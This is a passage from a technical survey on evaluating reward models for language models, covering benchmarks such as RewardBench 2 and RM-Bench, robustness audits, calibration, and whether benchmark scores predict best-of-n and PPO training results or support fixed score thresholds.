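| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 90.4% | 80.4% | 71.5% | 55.8% |
| WildReward-8B | 86.0% | 83.5% | 78.4% | 69.7% |

The second model in the table scores 94% on RewardBench but does worse than chance on the hard pairs. WildReward-8B, which Peng and colleagues trained themselves, has the lowest RewardBench score in the table and the highest score on the hard pairs. Newer models may have largely closed the gap between RewardBench and hard-pair scores. In June 2026, Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which gathers results published elsewhere, listed an overall RM-Bench score of 96 for a version of Skywork's second-generation reward model.

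RMB, a third test set from 2024, takes its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and includes items with more than two responses. Language models judge which response is better. Accuracy on RMB therefore measures agreement with those judgments, and a reward model that makes the same mistakes as the judge is marked correct.

### RewardBench 2

The successor to RewardBench contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users, with responses from 20 language models. In five of its six domains, a reward model scores four responses, one of them right, and gets credit only if it scores that one highest, so random guessing gives 25%. These results aren't comparable with pairwise accuracy. A model that scores the right response above a wrong one in 90% of pairs could get 70% in this format if each mistake falls on a different prompt, or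 90% if every prompt it gets wrong contains three mistakes.

According to *RewardBench 2*, the best result as of April 2026 was an average of 84.1% by Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Its scores varied widely by domain:

| Domain | Prompts | What a right response does | Who or what decides | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two language models that agree | 84.6% |
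| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program | 66.3% |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the correct answer | A majority vote of model answers, then a person | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as a rubric requires | A language model with the rubric, then a person | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | The construction: rejected responses answer an altered prompt | 98.4% |
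| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers | A person | 81.2% |

The average weights every domain equally, so one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt. Scores in the small domains are also noisy. Precise instruction following has 160 prompts, so the leading model's score of 66.3% has a margin of error of about 7 points at 95% confidence.

The test makers dropped about 30% of the factuality items because GPT-4o and Claude disagreed about them, and left out kinds of safety request on which reasonable developers differ. Removing these doubtful cases makes the labels more trustworthy and raises the highest accuracy a reward model can reach, but a gate on a real chatbot would have to handle such cases too.

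The ranking also includes prompted judges. The evaluators asked each judge either to pick the best of the four responses or to rate every response from 1 to 10, and reported whichever method worked better. Even with ratings, only their order affected the judge's score. A judge that gave the correct answer a 3 and the wrong answers a 2 would get full marks, but a developer who accepted only responses rated 5 or higher would reject the correct answer.

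The benchmark's makers found that reward models slightly favor the writing of the model they were built from, which is another reason to be careful with scores. They tested this using 977 prompts and responses from eight language models. They had to convert each reward model's scores into ranks before comparing them, because score ranges differ widely between reward models.

RewardBench 2 reports correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 between its scores and those on RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two halves of Frick and colleagues' benchmark, across 17 reward models that its makers trained or selected for further experiments. Some of the 17 were deliberately bad models, trained on data with the preferences reversed, which any sensible test would rank last. The order of strong models can change a great deal from one test set to another, as the table of RM-Bench results shows. A developer who wants a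 good ranking model therefore has reason to use several test sets, but none of them would detect a bad offset.

### Typos, links and reformatted answers

Real prompts are messier than benchmark prompts. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined how 26 reward models react to ten kinds of change that should not affect which response is better. Most were ordinary reward models, but the set also included prompted language models and implicit reward models.

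Five of the changes affect the prompt: formatting for emphasis, extra spaces around punctuation, a meaningless username, a meaningless web link, and typing errors. The other five affect the responses: synonyms, a longer, more detailed version, Markdown formatting, translation into another language, and a combination of the last three.

A simple test would count how many preferences flip. This misses a lot, because a reward model's preference for the right answer could fall from 95% to 55% without flipping. Zang and colleagues therefore compute the predicted preference for the labelled winner y⁺ over the loser y⁻ before the change and after it:

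M = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) and M′ = σ( r(x′, y′⁺) − r(x′, y′⁻) )

The difference D = M − M′ is the confidence lost on that comparison. The effect size is the mean of D divided by its standard deviation, and it measures how large and how consistent the loss is.

A permutation test checks whether a loss could be due to chance. If the change had no systematic effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often the result is at least as bad as the real one. If this happens in c of B random versions, the p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1). For example, if c is 4 and B is 999, the p-value is 0.005.

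Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. A perfectly robust model that faces ten independent tests at the 5% level has a 40% chance of failing at least one. Zang and colleagues correct for this with a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the failures it reports. With L tests, the standard procedure finds the largest k for which at least k p-values are no larger than 0.05 · k / L, and reports those. With ten tests, a single small p-value must be 0.005 or less to count, but if all ten are below 0.05, all ten count. Their version uses a looser threshold for a group of changes in which real effects appear to be common. A reward model fails if its loss is statistically significant and larger than a margin the user chooses.

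On RM-Bench's chat questions, translation significantly reduced the confidence of 22 of the 26 models, and synonyms did the same for 20. The paper reports that 21 models failed on both prompt changes and response changes, but its table of results shows significant losses from both for only 15 models, from response changes only for 7, and from neither for 4. Losses were rare on mathematics and code and much more common on chat and safety.

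Some of the losses may be justified. Zang and colleagues say that synonyms and translation change the semantic core of a response, and a clumsy synonym can make a good answer worse. The web links and typing errors are clearer evidence because they leave the responses unchanged. The link alone caused a significant loss in 13 models.

High accuracy and robustness don't imply each other. The top model on RewardBench 2 had its confidence fall under six of the ten changes. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 had no significant loss under any of them, but it scored 42.1% on the hard level of RM-Bench. Passing the audit doesn't establish accuracy, because a reward model that gave every response the same score would pass perfectly.

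The audit seems to matter for training. Zang and colleagues took five low-risk and five high-risk reward models and used each to train two language models, one on clean data and one on altered data. GPT-5 then compared the two. The higher the reward model's risk, the worse the language model trained on altered data did, with a rank correlation of −0.881. The sample was only ten reward models, and picking them from the two extremes makes a strong correlation easier to find.

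The audit can miss score changes that matter for a fixed threshold. If Markdown adds 2 points to both responses, D is zero and the reward model passes, but a fixed threshold would accept responses that it used to reject. The test also doesn't count gains in confidence. The top model on RewardBench 2 became more confident when the responses were longer or in Markdown, which is hard to justify if the content stayed the same.

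### Calibrated preferences

A Bradley–Terry model's preference probabilities are calibrated if, among all comparisons where the model gives a response a 70% chance of winning, that response wins 70% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the n predictions into bins by predicted probability and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · | f_b − p_b |

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, f_b is the share of them that came true, and p_b is their average predicted probability. Suppose a model makes 600 predictions averaging 70%, of which 66% come true, and 400 predictions averaging 90%, of which 80% come true. The ECE is 0.6 · 4 + 0.4 · 10, or 6.4 percentage points.

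Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They left out the Ties domain and used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items. With r₁ to r₄ for the four scores, the probability that response i is the best is

exp(r_i) / ( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄) )

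Thies and colleagues pooled the four predictions from every prompt and sorted them into ten bins of equal width. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate too, but not always, so a developer can't substitute one measure for the other. The two were most closely related on Focus and Safety and least closely on Math and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small slip in mathematics makes the whole answer wrong, so a model's confidence predicts correctness less well there.

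A reward model needs no skill to get a low ECE. If it gave all four responses the same score, it would predict 25% for each, and since 25% of the responses are right, its ECE would be zero. A predicted probability, such as 70%, can also mean two things. In training it stands for the share of annotators who would choose a response, but on a benchmark with verified answers it has to match the chance that the response is right. A model that accurately predicts how annotators split could therefore look underconfident on such a benchmark.

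Peng and colleagues measured calibration on pairs. Their reward model, WildReward, learned from the reactions of real users to single responses, which they sorted into four levels from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. It gives scores between 1 and 4. To turn a score gap d into a probability, they used Platt scaling:

confidence = σ( a · d + b )

Platt scaling's two numbers, a and b, were fitted on half of the normal level of RM-Bench and tested on the other half. WildReward's expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.76%, against 8.81% for ArmoRM. Platt scaling rescales the score gaps to fit the labels, so the result shows that WildReward's gaps contain usable information about confidence, but not that the raw gaps were calibrated.

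They also tried a threshold on the gap between the two scores. When they kept only the comparisons with a gap of at least 0.2, about half remained and accuracy rose to 87%, from 77% or 78% on all comparisons. The errors are wrong choices between two responses, so the threshold doesn't certify the quality of either one, although it resembles a certificate in form, with 50% coverage and a 13% error rate. The filter would keep two awful answers with scores of 1.1 and 1.6 but drop two excellent ones with scores of 3.7 and 3.8.

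Even perfectly calibrated preferences put no limit on the chance that a response is good. Suppose a reward model gives the first response a 75% chance of winning in each of 1,000 comparisons, and the first response wins 750 of them. These predictions are perfectly calibrated whether all 2,000 responses are good or all of them are bad, with the winners only slightly less bad than the losers.

### The Ties task and fixed thresholds

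None of the benchmarks described here reports the error at a fixed threshold. The Ties domain of *RewardBench 2* comes closest, because it tests whether a reward model can separate a group of right answers from a group of wrong ones. One of its prompts is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones.

The score combines two conditions. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. A model that scores red far above green when both are right may therefore lose credit, even if it scores brown, a wrong answer, below both.

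The first condition guarantees that some threshold perfectly separates the right answers from the wrong ones for that prompt. The second requires the right answers' scores to be close together compared with their distance from the wrong answers' scores, so the threshold can move somewhat without misclassifying any answers. Meeting both conditions takes more than ordinary accuracy, so models with similar overall averages can score differently on Ties. Two models with overall averages of 75.5% and 76.1% scored 67.4% and 88.3% on Ties.

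But the cutoff can be different for every prompt. Take a reward model that gives these scores:

| Prompt | Right answers | Wrong answer | Cutoffs that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a color of the rainbow | Red 5.0, green 4.8 | Brown 1.0 | Above 1.0, up to 4.8 |
| Name a prime number below 10 | Seven −1.0, three −1.2 | Nine −5.0 | Above −5.0, up to −1.2 |

Both prompts easily meet both conditions, but no single threshold works for both prompts. The conditions depend only on differences between scores on the same prompt, so the offset cancels, as it does in pairwise accuracy.

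RewardBench 2 already has the data to test a fixed threshold. Outside the Ties domain, it contains 7,052 responses, each labeled right or wrong. Someone could apply one cutoff to all of them and count the false acceptances and false rejections. The selective error wouldn't carry over to a deployed chatbot, because three in four responses are wrong by design and some of the errors were produced deliberately. But the test would show whether one cutoff can separate right from wrong responses across many prompts, which the leaderboard doesn't report.

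A fixed threshold depends on the last two properties in this table, neither of which the tests cover. Peng and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks mainly assess ranking within a prompt, and they ran a separate test of WildReward across prompts.

| Test | Within-prompt ranking | Calibrated preferences | Cross-prompt comparability | Calibrated quality of one response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
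| Accuracy on *RewardBench*, RM-Bench and RMB | Yes | No | No | No |
| Best-of-4 accuracy on *RewardBench 2* | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ties score on *RewardBench 2* | Yes, including the relative size of gaps | No | No | No |
| Audit by Zang and colleagues | Only whether preferences weaken after a change | No | No | No |
| ECE over four responses, Thies and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| ECE on pairs, Peng and colleagues | No | Yes, after Platt scaling | No | No |

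## Whether test results predict the quality of what a reward model produces

A developer may not need scores with a fixed meaning if good benchmark results predict good output. That output is either the response the reward model picks from a batch (best-of-n) or the language model it helps train (reinforcement learning). Researchers check this by running many reward models through the same benchmark and the same use, then calculating the correlation between the two sets of results. A correlation of 1 means that output quality rises in a straight line with benchmark score, 0 means no linear relationship, and a negative value means that higher benchmark scores tend to go with worse output. The published correlations are fairly high for best-of-n and much less dependable for reinforcement learning.

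### Nine language models and 12,190 votes

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a language model with it and ask people what they think of the result, but this is too expensive to do for every candidate. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran this test on nine reward models to learn which cheaper measurements predict the outcome. Their study was the first large test of this kind and produced their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations.

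Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. For every prompt, the top-scoring response became the preferred one, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The drawn rank was the same for every reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained a language model on each reward model's pairs, without using the reward model again. The nine resulting language models differed only in which reward model had labelled the data.

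Visitors to the public chatbot arena compared these nine models with each other and with three unmodified Llama models, casting 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. The best of the nine, trained with the reward model Athene-RM-70B, reached an Elo rating of 1216, and the worst reached 1172. With a 44-point lead, the best model would be expected to win about 56% of votes against the worst. Four of the nine scored slightly below the starting model's rating of 1178, although these differences are within the margin of error of about 10 points.

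Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on individual human votes best predicted the ratings, with an overall correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by the categories of prompt where it did worst, perhaps because a language model in training can exploit any weakness. A coarser measure, how closely a reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots matched the voters' ranking, had almost no correlation with the ratings.

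Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. This is weaker evidence against the benchmark than it seems, because the researchers had picked the nine reward models from among its high scorers. When all the models score near the top of a test, the remaining differences may come mostly from noise or from tuning to the test.

The 0.77 is also uncertain, because with only nine models its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared 12 measures across 12 domains, so the best result is probably partly due to luck. They caution that they tested one base model and one training method, and that reinforcement learning, where the reward model scores new responses throughout training, may have different requirements.

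### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

There is much more evidence for best-of-n. *RewardBench 2* used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, to write 16 responses to each prompt from seven existing test sets. These cover mathematics, code, reasoning, factual questions, instruction following and general chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's average score on the benchmark and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87.

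If benchmark score and selection quality were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.87 would mean that the reward model with the higher benchmark score is the better selector in about 84% of randomly drawn pairs. For two models only a point or two apart on the benchmark, the chance would be much closer to 50%. Among the domains, factuality scores had the highest correlation with overall results, and math scores strongly predicted which models would pick correct mathematics and code.

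The researchers also tried stronger language models, but so many of their 16 responses were correct that the reward models could make little difference, and results on different tasks stopped correlating with each other. The 0.87 figure therefore applies to selecting among responses from a fairly weak model. With a strong model, the choice of reward model may matter less, and the benchmark may predict the results less well.

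### Reinforcement learning and lineage

The same researchers then used 17 reward models in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. Each update makes responses with better-than-expected scores more likely. Training started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 across nine tasks.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
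|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the language model, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but with poor benchmark scores | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and made the best selections from 16 responses, but the language models trained with them barely improved. These reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same original base model as Tulu 3 and differs only in later training. The gap remained when the researchers weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Still, this is weak evidence for a general rule, because it comes from three reward models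 of one other lineage, tried on one language model. The experiment also doesn't show the cause.

Within the first row, the benchmark score made almost no difference. A language model trained with the reward model that scored 49.8 points reached 60.2, and one trained with the reward model that scored 68.7 points reached 59.8. The benchmark can therefore identify bad reward models but is little help in choosing among the decent ones.

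A single correlation would hide all this, because the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72 over all 17 reward models but −0.72 without the three poor models in the second row. *RewardBench 2* reports the same split between good and poor prediction for other benchmarks, including RM-Bench and the one by Frick and colleagues, so the problem is not specific to one set of questions.

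The PPO results are also somewhat optimistic, because for each reward model the researchers tried several training settings, saved copies of the language model during training and reported the best one. A developer would need an independent test of quality to identify that copy.

### Accuracy and regret

Differences in lineage can't be the whole explanation, because test results predict quality only loosely even among reward models with the same lineage. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same starting model on the same comparisons, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the "golden" reward model, whose scores define true quality, and the other nine as imperfect substitutes for it. This gave 90 pairings in which true quality was known exactly.

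They wanted to know how much a developer loses by optimizing for a substitute instead of the golden model, which they call policy regret. Their practical measure is the share of the possible gain that the developer still gets:

share of gain = ( J(π) − J(π₀) ) / ( J(π\*) − J(π₀) )

Here J is the average golden score of a language model's responses, π₀ is the starting model, π is the model optimized for the substitute, and π\* is the model optimized for the golden scores. If π₀ averages 1, π averages 2, and π\* averages 3, the developer gets half of the possible gain.

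The correlation between a substitute's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. The more accurate of two substitutes was the better choice in about 83% of cases for best-of-n and 73% for PPO, based on the reported Kendall rank correlations. Substitutes with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different gains. Real reward models differ in many more ways than their share of flipped labels, so accuracy might predict less well for them.

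Part of the reason is that accuracy counts every pair equally, while optimization depends on some pairs more than others. Wen and colleagues sorted responses by golden score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response better predicted results for best-of-n, while accuracy on pairs of a top and a middling response better predicted results for PPO. They attribute this to PPO pushing the language model further, into the region of high golden scores, so the reward model's mistakes there matter more. A developer would learn little about that region from a benchmark in which the wrong answers are plainly wrong.

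The subject of the prompts also matters, but mainly for best-of-n. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with gains in mathematics under best-of-n, but only 0.15 under PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that prompts of different types influence each other during training, since every update changes the weights used for all of them. They also found that testing on more responses per prompt made accuracy a better predictor, even with the same number of labels.

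### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Another reason applies to reinforcement learning but not to best-of-n. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training also depends on the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the language model's own responses to a prompt. If the scores are close together, training is slow, even if the reward model ranks the responses perfectly.

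A simplified case shows why. Suppose a language model gives a good answer with probability p and a poor one with probability 1 − p, and training adjusts one number z, with p = σ(z). The expected score is p · r(good) + (1 − p) · r(poor), and each training step changes z in proportion to the slope of this expression:

slope = p(1 − p) · ( r(good) − r(poor) )

The variance of the scores is p(1 − p) · ( r(good) − r(poor) )². For a given p, the variance and the step size both depend only on the gap between r(good) and r(poor), so a low variance means small steps.

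We compare two reward models. The language model starts with p at 50%. It can also write gibberish, but does so too rarely to affect training.

| | Good answer | Poor answer | Gibberish | Pairs in the right order | Good answers after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 5.0 | 4.9 | −20.0 | 3 of 3 | 56% |
| Reward model B | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2 of 3 | 94% |

Model A has perfect accuracy, but it uses nearly all of its score range to separate gibberish from everything else, and the language model already avoids gibberish. Model B wrongly ranks gibberish above a poor answer, which does no harm as long as the language model hardly ever writes gibberish. Model B also puts a gap of 2 points between the answers the language model does write, which makes the first training step 20 times as large as with Model A. The two would do equally well in best-of-n because both rank the good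 answer first. This may be one reason benchmarks predict best-of-n results better than training results.

Multiplying model A's scores by 20 would work on this prompt, but no single factor suits every prompt if the gap between likely answers is 0.1 on some and 2 on others. Rescaling each prompt's scores separately avoids this problem but inflates meaningless differences on prompts where all the answers are equally good.

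The variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model. The same reward model can give one language model's typical responses widely varying scores and another's similar scores, so no reward model is good for training every language model. This might contribute to the lineage effect, though nobody has shown that it does. Razin and colleagues add that accuracy depends on which responses the test contains. During training, a reward model scores only the current language model's responses to the training prompts, so its accuracy on a benchmark with other prompts and responses may be misleading.

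Wen and colleagues tested part of this concern and found that test sets with responses from the language model they were optimizing didn't consistently predict its gains better than test sets with responses from other models. But they tried only four language models of similar size. The evidence on prompts fits Razin and colleagues' view better. In the PPO experiments, the two reward models that had learned from different prompts produced weaker language models than those that had learned from similar ones.

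### Better benchmark scores, worse language models

The mechanism can produce what some researchers call the accuracy paradox, in which the more accurate of two reward models trains the worse language model. In the PPO experiments, the reward model with the highest benchmark score of the 17, at 72.9, trained the language model to an average of 54.5, barely above where it started. Another reward model, which scored 49.8 on the benchmark, trained it to 60.2. The two reward models differ in lineage, so accuracy did not cause the poor result, but a developer who chose between them by benchmark score would still have picked the wrong one.

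Generative reward models write an explanation and then a verdict on which of two responses is better. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two with nearly identical accuracy. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, RRM-32B chose the right response in 74.7% of pairs and Qwen3-14B in 74.1%, and they were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. The researchers used each to train Qwen3-8B with PPO, giving a reward of +1 if the generative model preferred the new response to a fixed reference answer and −1 otherwise. The average reward rose steadily in both runs. Qwen3-8B improved on independent tests when Qwen3-14B was the judge, but its performance collapsed when RRM-32B was.

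Lai and colleagues attribute this to correct verdicts with bad reasons. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge rightly picks the kinder reply but gives that reply's bulleted list as the reason. A language model trained on such verdicts may learn to write bulleted lists. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had an explanation that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, partly from human reviewers' comments, and also judged the matches. Its judgements agreed well with human annotators', but the check covered only 53 cases.

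They then compared ordinary accuracy with the share of pairs in which both the verdict and the explanation were right, as predictors of the trained language model's average performance.

| Benchmark | Correlation for accuracy | Correlation for accuracy with matching explanation |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 |
| Frick and colleagues' human votes | 0.220 | 0.963 |

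This large contrast seems to rest on only seven reward models: Qwen3 at two sizes, two retrained versions of each, and RRM-32B. With so few models, a correlation of 0.366 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.9. Much of the contrast comes from RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations on HelpSteer3 are about 0.81 for plain accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure. Excluding it would be unfair, since developers want to foresee a collapse, but it is only one observation. Two of the seven also learned from explanations by Gemini 3 Pro, which may have improved both their scores on the stricter measure and how well they trained other models.

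The finding also doesn't carry over directly to ordinary reward models, which give no explanation to check. In addition, the generative reward models in this experiment gave only a verdict against a reference answer, with no score to compare with a threshold.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) used ordinary reward models with numerical scores, but only six. Their benchmark has 2,830 pairs in which both responses are generally good but only one meets a particular user's wishes. They used each reward model for best-of-16 and for PPO with a small language model, and a larger language model graded the output against the user's wishes. They describe benchmark accuracy as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a language model.

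Ma and colleagues' results don't support such a strong claim. The rank correlation between accuracy and output quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, higher than for the two earlier personalized benchmarks they compared. But a random ordering of six models would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. They respond to a concern about sample size by noting that each accuracy is based on roughly a thousand pairs per domain. That makes the individual accuracies precise, but the correlation still has only six data points.

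The least accurate of the six, a 1.8-billion-parameter model that averaged 54%, came second in both uses. Leaving it out raises the rank correlation for PPO from 0.37 to 0.90. The most accurate model came first in both uses, so choosing by accuracy would have worked here. PPO with two of the other reward models left the language model worse than before training.

### Choosing a reward model and reading its score

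These correlations compare reward models with each other, so they can only justify choosing one reward model over another. For best-of-n, picking one with a clearly higher benchmark score is a reasonable bet. For reinforcement learning, a developer would do better to use the benchmark only to rule out weak candidates, prefer a reward model from the same lineage as the language model, and compare the remaining candidates in short training runs with an independent test of quality. *RewardBench 2* recommends applying a top-scoring reward model's data and training method to one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

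A correlation across reward models doesn't show what level of quality any one model's score corresponds to. The offsets that pairwise training leaves undetermined affect neither the benchmark results nor the picks from the 16 responses, so they don't affect the correlation of 0.87. Even if the correlation were exactly 1, the selective error at a fixed threshold could be anything.

Output quality transfers no better than the score does. The best of the 17 reward models at selecting responses reached an average of 56.4 in best-of-16, but that number also depends on the model that generated the responses (Tulu 3 8B SFT), the tasks and the number of responses. The same reward model, with the same benchmark score, would probably produce better results if it chose among a stronger model's responses.

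Frick and colleagues had a program mark responses as correct or incorrect, then calculated the area under the ROC curve, which summarises how well scores separate the two groups across all possible thresholds. This measure was among the better predictors of the human votes, but it doesn't test a fixed threshold on raw scores. Before calculating it, they rescaled the scores separately for each prompt, so that the lowest of its 32 responses got 0 and the highest got 1. A rescaled score of 0.8 means "near the top of this batch", which a gate can't compute from a single response. They also discarded every prompt on which all 32 responses were correct or all were incorrect. Best-of-n's choice can't affect correctness on such prompts, but a fixed threshold can still fail, because it should accept all 32 responses in the first case and none in the second.

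## Whether equal scores on different prompts mean equal quality

Pairwise training allows any offset for a prompt, but a trained reward model still gives each prompt a particular one. The offset may follow quality, so that prompts with better answers get higher scores, or it may follow something irrelevant, such as the length of the prompt. Researchers can check this by comparing scores with human ratings across many prompts. In the experiments so far, scores were partly comparable. They improved selection from a mixed pool, but the error rate at a fixed cutoff rose when researchers applied the cutoff to another dataset.

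### Differences between prompts and within them

Write s(x, i) for the score of response i to prompt x, and split it into two parts:

s(x, i) = m(x) + d(x, i)

Here m(x) is the average score of the responses to prompt x, and d(x, i) is response i's deviation from that average. The total variance is the variance of the averages (the between-prompt variance) plus the average variance within prompts. If the answers to one prompt score 1 and 3 and the answers to another score 5 and 7, the between-prompt variance is 4 and the within-prompt variance is 1, so 80% of the variance lies between prompts. Human ratings can be split in the same way.

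Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, applied this split to a prompted judge. GPT-5 graded four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the grades with reference scores that came with the data. The overall correlation was 0.47, which many developers would accept. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation fell to 0.27. Picking the highest-graded response captured only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would bring over a random one.

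About 74% of the variance in the grades lay between prompts, and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation combines the two levels in these proportions:

r = √(0.74 · 0.81) · r_between + √(0.26 · 0.19) · r_within

With r at 0.47 and r_within at 0.27, the correlation between prompt averages must be about 0.53, and the within-prompt term contributes only 0.06 of the 0.47. The judge's agreement with the reference was mostly about which prompts had good answers. That doesn't help best-of-4, which chooses among four answers to the same prompt.

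Coarse grades made the ranking worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and gave two responses to the same prompt the same grade about two-thirds of the time. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare two responses directly, it captured 61% of the possible gain from choosing between them, up from 21% with separate grades on the same pairs. Some of those pairs were very easy, but GPT-5 could clearly order responses better than it did through its grades.

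A fixed threshold needs scores to reflect differences in average quality between prompts, which best-of-n can't use. If all four answers to a prompt are bad, the threshold has to reject all four, which it can do only if the prompt's average score is low. In Landesberg's data, a score that ranked responses perfectly within every prompt but had the same average on all prompts could reach a correlation of at most √0.19, or 0.44, with the reference. A score that reflected only the prompt averages could reach √0.81, or 0.90, though it would be useless for best-of-4. So a scorer may work decently with a threshold despite failing Landesberg's test, or poorly despite passing it.

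This doesn't show whether a preference reward model's average score for each prompt is useful. Landesberg's judge gave absolute grades, which can reflect differences between prompts, whereas a pairwise loss depends only on score differences within a prompt.

### Selecting the best 30% from a pool

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested reward models directly. Its main data came from HelpSteer, a 2023 dataset in which annotators rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. The researchers used 378 prompts with four responses each, and a single annotator had rated each response independently. A reward model scored all 1,512 responses, and the researchers kept the 454 with the highest scores, regardless of prompt. They then calculated the average human rating of those 454 responses.

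The test covered six core reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on comparisons and three on ratings. The sets they selected had average human ratings between 3.20 and 3.33. Random selection would give 2.83, and sorting by the human ratings would give 3.73, so the models achieved roughly 40% to 55% of the possible gain over random selection.

Some of that gain could come from ranking within prompts alone. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the offsets to isolate their contribution. Two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each wrote six new responses to every prompt. The reward model scored these twelve reference responses, and the researchers subtracted their average score from the score of each original response to that prompt. This left the order within every prompt unchanged, but the pooled selection got worse for all six models.

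| Reward model | Learned from | Average rating selected, raw scores | Change after subtraction | Share of set replaced | Rating of responses removed | Rating of responses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Comparisons | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Comparisons | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 |
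| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 |

The change is the share replaced multiplied by the difference between the last two columns. For the first model, this is 0.50 · (2.65 − 3.31), or −0.33. After the subtraction, 29 to 102 fewer responses came from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers, and 28 to 91 more came from the third with the worst-rated answers.

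If the offsets had been mostly arbitrary, removing them should have helped, so they must have contained real information about quality, even in the three models whose training did not determine them. But the subtraction removes the useful and arbitrary parts of an offset together, so the result shows only that the useful part mattered more. The twelve references also add some noise. With references from a third language model, Phi-3.5-mini, the losses were smaller, between 0.02 and 0.26 points.

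The loss appeared whether the researchers kept 10% of the responses or 70%, and for five of the six models it was largest at 10%. It also appeared with other measures of quality. On IFEval, where a program checks whether a response obeys the instructions, the share of selected responses that passed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. On summaries of news articles, five of the six models selected summaries with less of the important content, though for one of the five the change could easily be due to chance. The sixth, ArmoRM, showed a tiny gain. Two prompted judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points on HelpSteer.

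The raw offsets were still far from perfect. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated that taking the ideal number of responses from each prompt, while keeping each model's own order within prompts, would have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Perfecting the order within prompts as well would have added only another 0.04 to 0.06. The calculation is optimistic because it uses the same noisy ratings to choose the ideal numbers and to measure the result. Even so, comparing across prompts was a much bigger problem for these models than ranking within them.

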